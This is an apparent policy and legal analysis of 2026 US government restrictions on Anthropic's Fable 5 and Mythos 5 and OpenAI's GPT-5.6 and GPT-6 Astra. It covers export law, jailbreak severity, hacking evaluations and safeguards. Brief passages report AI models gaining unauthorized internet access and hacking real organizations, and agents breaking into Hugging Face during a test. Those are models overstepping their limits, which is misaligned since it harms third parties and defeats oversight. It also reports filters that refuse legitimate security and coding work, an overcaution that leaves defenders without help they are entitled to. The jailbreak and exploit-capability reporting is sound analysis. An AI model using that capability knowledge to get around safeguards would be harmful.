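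A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users were allowed to use its hacking skills. Officials may also have been worried about who had access to Mythos. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that weeks before the order, officials objected to Anthropic giving a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos and considered export controls, but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributed the June order to concern that a group linked to China had used Mythos. That would fit Lutnick's reference to military intelligence better than Amazon's findings do. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought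 the risk had a factual basis in what was publicly known about the models' abilities, but called a license requirement covering every foreign person on these grounds unprecedented.

### Could any model pass?

Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". No developer can stop every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, any model could be recalled once someone tried hard enough to find one.

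Such a rule would also reward carelessness, because a company could protect itself from reports of jailbreaks by blocking less. Stamos pointed out that GPT-5.5, which had no filter of this kind, would do what Amazon had to trick Fable 5 into doing.

Officials seem to have had a different standard in mind. One told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration. On this view, the strength of the underlying model matters most, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is more alarming than the same flaw in a weaker model's, even if it has let through only harmless output so far.

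This is a reasonable position, and it answers the complaint that the government singled out Fable 5 for something every model could do. But it can't be the whole standard, because the safeguards on a Mythos-class model will always have gaps. The government accepted this when it let Fable 5 return. The new filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but nobody could guarantee that it would block techniques not yet discovered.

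Officials and companies had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4. Testers rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. They add up the ratings to get a level, which they can then raise but not lower. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools is level 0 regardless of the other factors.

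Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding it just before then would have been serious, but the same trick would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding would presumably also rate 0, since weaker models could match it. Anthropic was drafting a rule that would have decided its own case in its favor, so others will want a say in it. Still, the comparison with existing tools resembles the foreign availability test that regulators already apply to satellite images.

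### The case for acting first

A company can turn a hosted model back on after a shutdown, but nobody can undo a break-in at a hospital. If officials act on a false alarm, people go back to the previous model for a while, whereas if they wait and the alarm is real, attackers may use the model before anyone finishes checking. When the evidence is incomplete and the stakes are high, that difference favors acting. Officials thought the stakes were high. On June 30, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

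The details of June 12 also help the government's case. The warning came from a company that had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Anthropic's customers lost confidence. Five more companies raised concerns within hours. Anthropic and the government then took two weeks to review the report together, so officials could not have waited for an agreed answer. If officials were going to pull the model, the third day was a good time because few people depended on it yet.

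A later disclosure strengthens the argument that officials should not rely only on a developer's assurances. On July 30 Anthropic revealed that Claude models had on three occasions gained unauthorized internet access and hacked real organizations, according to the *Oversight Letter to Anthropic Regarding Security Incidents* from Rep. Casar's office. One of the models was Mythos 5, and another was Opus 4.7, which the June order did not cover. Officials did not cite these incidents among their reasons in June.

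All this justifies a short stop better than a long one. By Friday night Anthropic had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do what the report described, and government testers could have repeated that check over the weekend. Officials could then have lifted the order, or narrowed it to Fable 5 so that defenders got Mythos 5 back. Stamos said that when the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again. Four days after the order, he said, Anthropic still had no idea what would satisfy the administration.

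### The return in two stages

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, including security researcher Nicholas Carlini and its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, according to Quartz (2026). They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and talks continued almost daily. Lutnick and Bessent helped calm the dispute, though the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5's return in late June.

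Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to more than 100 US companies and agencies listed in an annex to his letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's own. The government in effect replaced a rule about nationality with a list of approved employers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change that list "at any time".

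| Period | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | General public | Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | None | None |
| June 26 to 30 | None | More than 100 approved US organizations |
| From July 1 | General public, with a stricter filter | Approved US organizations, with more to follow |

Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, it returned before Fable 5. The government could choose who used Mythos 5 but not who used Fable 5.

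Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In exchange, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could bring the restrictions back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The same day Anthropic published more detailed promises:

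- **Early access:** designated government testers get models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and the safeguards around them, before broad release.
- **Warnings:** Anthropic tells the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- **Joint research:** dedicated Anthropic teams and a significant amount of computing power support the government's testing.
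- **A common standard:** the company works with the government and its rivals on a voluntary security standard for frontier models.

These promises cover much more than the jailbreak. The executive order let developers choose whether to show the government their next models, but Anthropic had now agreed to cooperate on future models under the threat of renewed controls. Kessler told the House committee that other developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's review process.

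Some Glasswing partners still lacked access to Mythos 5 after the government withdrew the controls. The model no longer required a license, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access for these partners, including foreign ones.

### What changed for users

Fable 5 returned with a new filter trained to catch the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug might therefore get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead.

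Moussouris had predicted that nobody could fix this behavior without making the model worse for defenders. The filter did stop the technique, but it also made the model worse for defenders, as she had predicted. She titled her July post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, reports that a company investigating a break-in by an OpenAI model had to use a Chinese model because American ones refused too much of the work.

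Some users also complained that the model had become more restricted than at its launch, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had promised subscribers on several paid plans Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, but they got only three days of it. When the model returned, they could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7, a date the company later moved to July 12. After that, they had to pay for extra use.

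### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in court when the June order arrived. The label dated from February, when the company refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that ending the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic had been "the right move". Stamos suggested that officials issued the order because they panicked over something they did not fully understand or, less charitably, because they wanted an excuse to punish a company that would not submit.

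The administration's allies denied any link, and several facts support their denial. The complaint came from Amazon, not the Pentagon. Officials had let the launch go ahead three days earlier. In the South Korean dispute, they had dropped the idea of controls as soon as Anthropic cooperated. They lifted the June order in less than three weeks. During those weeks they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, though OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government.

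Officials said they had tried cooperation first. One told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the Atlantic Council. Others told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the company had never refused to fix a problem.

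Both sides may be telling the truth about the central point. Officials wanted the model taken down, and Anthropic could have refused while remaining willing to fix any flaw it was shown. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. This account suggests that the order was partly punishment for how the company behaved on June 12, which is not the kind of punishment critics suspected. A regulator can reasonably be tougher on a company that won't cooperate in an emergency, but the danger from a jailbreak does not depend on the company's attitude.

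No public evidence shows whether the Pentagon dispute caused the order. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, and the government has not published the assessment that Kessler described. A lawsuit could force the government to release such records, and on June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court to strike down the order.

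## Whether using a model counts as an export

That customer was Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and Legion relied on Fable 5 to build its product. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion also planned to ask the court to block enforcement of the June 12 order while the case went on. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that officials could do the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

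The complaint argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law and emergency law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Much of the export argument depends on whether Anthropic exports something when a model running on its machines answers a question from a developer in Canada. If it does, the Commerce Department can demand a license, but otherwise the department had no power under export law to stop the answer, however dangerous the model was.

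### Lutnick's two grounds

The department writes its export regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on one section of that act and one regulation. The section, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the department tell a company that particular exports need a license because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

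Lutnick had reason to cite both, because the section on emerging technology is not limited to particular countries and the regulation covers any item under the department's authority, emerging or not. But both apply only when somebody exports an item, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. If using a hosted model is none of these, neither supports the order.

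Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step toward a public rule. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world and concerned two products that no export rule had restricted before.

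He treated sending or taking the models out of the United States as an export, and also releasing them to a foreign national. When the foreign national is inside the United States, the regulations call the release a "deemed export". Suppose an engineer at an aircraft factory in Texas shows controlled technical drawings to an Indian colleague. The law treats the factory as having exported the drawings to India, so the factory needs a license if it would need one to ship them there. A release in this sense has to reveal technology or source code to the recipient.

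### The weights, the answers and the model itself

In export law, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a weapon or a machine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified the items that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were supposedly required for. He might have named hacking software, but then he would have had to show that the models were required for it, and Anthropic's tests suggested that weaker models could do what had alarmed officials. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996.

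*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the models' weights, the dangerous answers the models can produce, and any access to the running models. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the weights the best fit for export law because whoever has them can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

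In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the government's list of controlled items, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would abandon the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the department formally removed the entry for weights only in November 2026. Lutnick did not rely on that entry in June. According to Mayer Brown, his letter was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

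Officials could have made a narrower and clearer rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the government first work out which technical features concern it, then publish a control in a temporary category that the regulations keep for items not yet on the list. That would tell other developers whether the control covered their models.

Anthropic also had a possible defense in an exception for software already in wide circulation. Harvard Law Review considers this defense plausible because Fable 5 was already open to the public. But Anthropic had given the public access to Fable 5, not a copy, so the defense is strongest if using a model counts as receiving it, which Anthropic would presumably deny. The defense still has some force as a fallback, because if every user did receive Fable 5, Anthropic had arguably published it three days before Lutnick wrote. The exception would not help with Mythos 5,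 which only selected partners could use.

### Does answering a prompt release anything?

In 2016 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release, because neither has to reveal the technology inside. Someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet formula sees the formula, not the weights or source code that produced it. Harvard Law Review concludes that, on this reading, the department had no authority to keep foreign nationals inside the United States from using the model.

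BIS had also given three opinions on cloud computing, in which customers use software or computing power on somebody else's machines. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarizes them:

| Year | Situation | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A customer rents computing power and uses it to create controlled technology, then downloads the result abroad | The company renting out the computing power is not the exporter |
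| 2011 | A cloud company's foreign technicians can reach customers' controlled data | The cloud company does not need deemed-export licenses for them |
| 2014 | Customers use a program over the internet without downloading it | Nobody exports the software |

The 2014 opinion covers the case most similar to a chatbot. A foreign customer who uses Fable 5 through a browser does not receive the model, just as one who uses an accounting program through a browser does not receive the program. The opinions are not conclusive, since each depends on its own facts and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. But companies had relied on them for years, and they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

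Congress seemed to share the view that remote use lay outside the law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let the department require licenses when a foreign person uses a controlled item over the internet and the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Latham & Watkins quotes Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for foreigners who use advanced chips remotely. If he is right about chips, it is hard to see where BIS got that authority for models.

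A government lawyer could answer that Congress sometimes writes a bill to remove doubt, so the bill does not prove that the government lacked the power. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority over cloud services and says it could change how the bureau interprets its powers over AI models. Even so, the department would have a clearer case if the bill had passed. But it would still need to show that a model is a controlled item, because the bill extends only to items the regulations already cover.

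Officials could also get around the cloud opinions by treating the model's answer as the export, since Anthropic does send that to the user. Rozenshtein argues that an answer might itself be technology if it contains information necessary for something the regulations control, such as equipment for cyberattacks. A detailed plan for breaking into a bank's network might qualify, but the spreadsheet formula would not.

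That argument would support a rule about certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and mentioned no particular answers. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. A court would then have to decide how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, which Anthropic and officials disagreed about. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested look like "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release.

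Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, see a more basic problem with applying export rules to AI models. They describe the rules as "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties", while a model produces new answers on demand for people who may not be identifiable. An official can read a technical drawing before deciding whether to license it, but nobody can read every answer a model might give.

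### The copying argument

The government's best reply is that users can get more than answers from a model, since distillation lets them copy some of its abilities into another model. If a Chinese laboratory can copy much of what makes Fable 5 valuable this way, keeping the weights on Anthropic's machines gives the United States little protection. Anthropic would have trouble denying the danger, since it has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities.

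Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A compiler turns the source code programmers write into object code, which a computer runs. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, though the work is slow and difficult. The regulations nevertheless say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release.

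This answer works well for foreign engineers in Chicago but is weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion for object code applies to deemed exports inside the United States. Distillation is also more than a theoretical risk if Anthropic's accusations are true. But it takes a very large number of questions, so the danger would better justify limits on unusually heavy use, or on customers with ties to particular laboratories, than cutting off a Canadian developer who asks a few dozen questions a day.

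### A list of countries and a worldwide order

Even if using a model is an export, Lutnick still had to justify extending controls from the military intelligence services of a few countries to everyone without American citizenship or lawful residence. He did not explain which military uses the models would serve. Companies incorporated abroad also count as foreign persons, so the order applied to a Danish hospital as fully as to a Chinese intelligence agency.

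Officials could say that a hosted model makes the wider limit necessary, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in another country and Anthropic would see only that company. A group linked to China has reportedly used Mythos, which makes this worry more concrete. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive on similar grounds. Loveless considers a quick and sweeping suspension the conservative choice, but that assumes there was an export to stop.

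### How the order reached Americans

Export law does not stop Americans in the United States from using an American company's model. The June 12 order cut them off only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Export controls are therefore an unreliable way to set a ceiling for Americans. If companies checked identity better, a future order of this kind would restrict Americans less, but foreigners would probably stay locked out for longer because the order would cause less trouble at home.

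The limit can also lead American companies to restrict their own staff's access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company might have built the model into a sales platform or coding tool that foreign employees and contractors use. Some tools switch automatically to the newest model, so the company might not realize it was using a restricted one. The law firm advised clients to identify which tools and people could access the two models and to record when they cut off access. A careful employer with 30 foreign engineers among 400 staff might find it simplest to switch the model off for everyone.

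Although Legion is an American company, it lost access along with every other customer. Its Canadian developers would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to tell the company's employees apart.

### Other powers over domestic users

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions, covers services more easily than export law does. The Treasury Department already uses it to ban supplying some cloud-based services to Russia. But Congress added an exception, the Berman Amendment, that protects trade in "informational materials", which include publications and films. Legion argued that the exception protects Fable 5 and its answers, and Harvard Law Review considers this arguable.

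The part of the emergency act that covers dealings in property also requires a foreign interest in that property, so an American's conversation with an American company's model would seem to fall outside it. Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency in 2019 over foreign threats to American information technology, concerns technology coming into the country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also mentions the rules on arms exports, which once covered encryption software. Those rules, too, concern what foreigners receive.

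A limit that applies openly to Americans would therefore most likely need a new law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches that conclusion even though it supports letting the government keep dangerous models off the market. It cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should act. He argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, it needs meaningful standards and a defined process, which Lutnick's letter lacked.

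### Free speech

A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. A model produces text, and people use it to write letters, legal briefs and political pamphlets. When the government bars a company from offering the model, it also prevents people from reading and writing with it, before anyone has said anything harmful. American courts are especially suspicious of such prior restraints.

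Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, which researchers write and discuss, but not the model's weights. They think it probably also protects text that a person creates with a model, because the model is then a tool for that person's speech, though the model has no speech rights of its own. If they are right, a law against releasing weights would face a weaker speech objection than a law against using a hosted model. Export law also fits weights better than it fits the other parts of an AI system, but most people use frontier models as hosted services.

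Mark and Scher nevertheless expect courts to uphold a system in which companies need government approval before releasing a model. They call this an administrative prior restraint, like a parade permit, which courts accept when the rules limit officials' discretion and let applicants challenge a refusal. An AI developer would know in advance what it had to prove and could contest the decision. Mark and Scher distinguish an approval system from a direct ban on particular speech, such as an order classifying AI research, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

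The paper predates the June 12 order by nine months and supports a kind of system that the order did not create. Lutnick gave Anthropic no standard it could meet, no reasons specific to the models and no end date for the restriction. Similar faults led the first appeals panel to side with Daniel Bernstein over his encryption program. The free-speech argument against the June order is therefore stronger than the one against approval rules in general, even if models' answers deserve only modest protection.

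Mark and Scher worry instead that the ordinary process for writing approval rules may be too slow for AI. Congress could let an agency act faster, but the agency would then have less time to hear objections, and courts would judge the system partly on whether it heard them.

### The end of the lawsuit, and a new rule on chips

No court settled any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and by July 7 Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The government had also changed its encryption rules before a larger group of judges could rehear Bernstein's case. Officials can avoid an unfavorable ruling by withdrawing or changing a rule, though in June they had other good reasons to lift the order. A company that drops a suit this early can usually refile it, which could matter because Lutnick kept the right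 to reimpose the restrictions.

In November the department took a broader view of its power over remote use, though of chips rather than models. BIS issued an interim rule, effective November 19, that requires a license for certain hardware if the exporter knows the hardware is going to a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries. In its press release, BIS (2026) wrote that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

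The rule departs from the 2009 opinion that providing computing power is not subject to export controls. WilmerHale doubts that the department has the authority for all of it, especially since BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that supplying Chinese companies with such computing power from exported chips has been illegal since 2023. The industry had widely understood this to be legal, and members of Congress apparently had too.

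The rule covers models indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for companies in the listed countries. A data center in Malaysia could therefore need a license to keep running a model for a Chinese customer. But this control depends on a chip that somebody shipped abroad. When a model runs in the United States for a customer in Canada, no hardware crosses the border, so the rule does little to support the theory behind the June order.

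The Remote Access Security Act would come closer to supplying the missing authority, but as of late November only the House had passed it, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defense bill, and the Remote Access Security Act was not among the three that Eastland names in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

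## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: releases limited by time and by subject

In late June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline, the White House held back the next frontier model without using export law. It asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6 to the general public, and OpenAI agreed. Ten weeks later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at hacking, and promised paying customers access within days. OpenAI limited Astra by subject rather than by time, and the available evidence suggests that it chose those limits itself.

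### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Lutnick had signed the Anthropic order 12 days earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

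Officials considered GPT-5.6 equal to Mythos, and OpenAI's own tests partly support that. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but never assembled a complete attack by itself.

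On June 26 OpenAI opened three GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners through its API and its coding tool Codex, but not through ChatGPT. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that roughly 20 customers were approved and that OpenAI had not named them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the approval process as sharing names with the government and getting its feedback. OpenAI expected to add more customers the following week.

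OpenAI also objected publicly that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It said it had agreed because this seemed the surest way to a wider release within weeks. Altman told his staff he hoped for that release a couple of weeks later, and it came on July 9. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that OpenAI widened the preview globally shortly before then.

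The preview also held back two smaller models, Terra and Luna. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price, and Luna was cheaper still. For people who wanted Terra, the delay mostly meant paying more for similar performance. There was some security reason to include the smaller models, though, because OpenAI reported better hacking results for all three models when they had more time to reason.

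OpenAI planned to use the preview to test its safeguards. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and human testers were to attack the safeguards for two more weeks. OpenAI also wanted to learn whether its filters interfered with legitimate work. When a filter flagged a possibly dangerous answer, the model could stop partway while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate requests. About 20 customers could report such problems in their own work, but their reports could not show how the filters would treat the far more varied questions that people ask ChatGPT.

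It is hard to tell how much of the delay the government caused. OpenAI's own reason for a phased release, given in the same announcement, was that it could not foresee every way people might combine the model with other tools. The company might therefore have taken some of those two weeks anyway, and only the rest would count as a government ceiling.

Critics objected more to the method of the limits than to their length. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already told Fortune that the government was building "a backdoor licensing regime" out of existing powers. The limits also worried foreign customers. For *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs (2026) asked the State Department whether the administration's recent restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, its effort to build a US-led coalition on AI. A representative replied that American dominance and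 the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

### What the Critical rating means

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
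- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from nothing more than a broad goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra met that level.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which supplies 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch for each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be too high because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, remembered a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.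 Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

Long attacks on real software are better evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, standard tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realized that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

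Outside results were more mixed. Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't fit well with a definition that requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's rating relies heavily on its own browser and operating system tests, and it looks like a cautious reading of the evidence. Skeptics who took Anthropic's warnings about Mythos for advertising could be equally suspicious of OpenAI's rating, but the rating led to weeks of delay for OpenAI.

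### What the public version refuses

The public version of Astra helps with defensive work such as secure code review but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It also restricts large automated searches for flaws. People with a legitimate need for more help can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's program for vetted security workers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue suits most defenders and covers finding flaws, analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work, for customers with permission to test systems by attacking them.

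OpenAI measured how often each version completed tasks that defenders may legitimately need.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, public | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, public | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing defenses by simulated attack | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analyzing and patching flaws. The tier still has firm limits, and in a separate test Astra with Blue access fully completed only 3.5 percent of arbitrary hacking requests. Outside Daybreak, Astra was slightly less useful than GPT-5.6 for both kinds of work in the table, even though it is the stronger model. The gap between what the best model could do and what the public could do with it therefore grew.

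OpenAI rates Astra "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning it might give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The public version therefore withholds some help with risky laboratory work, such as fixing a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. Vetted life-science organizations can apply for more help. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63 percent when OpenAI counted its refusals as wrong answers and 90 percent when it counted them as right, so it refused or only partly answered about a quarter of the questions.

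### OpenAI's delays and the government's review

OpenAI chose to make several of the delays itself. Earlier that summer, agents running its models in a hacking test had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the company paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. On August 7 it stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security rules. It did not restart a large training run for future versions until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release".

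Officials reviewed Astra before its release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman stressed that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The article gives no dates for the review and mentions no changes that officials requested. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing its delay, so a review of up to 30 days could have taken place almost entirely within the time the company was already taking. If so, the review delayed public access little or not at all.

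OpenAI still released the model in stages. Daybreak organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For advanced security work, OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue.

Officials had limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, then let a more dangerous model, Astra, go on general sale ten weeks later. One likely reason is that they had no review process in June but had one by September. Astra's safeguards were also stronger. It refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed that set to defeat its older models, so the comparison favors Astra, but the improvement was probably real.

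Government pressure may still have shaped Astra's limits, even if no official asked for them. OpenAI had seen officials take Fable 5 offline over one narrow jailbreak, which gave it a reason to block more than it otherwise would have. The test of whether a company would have limited access without hearing from the government cannot settle such a case, because a company can anticipate what officials want.

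Astra's release also partly answers Conner's question about whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The unpublished terms did not prevent the UK's AI Security Institute from testing Astra, and OpenAI's system card includes the institute's findings.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2

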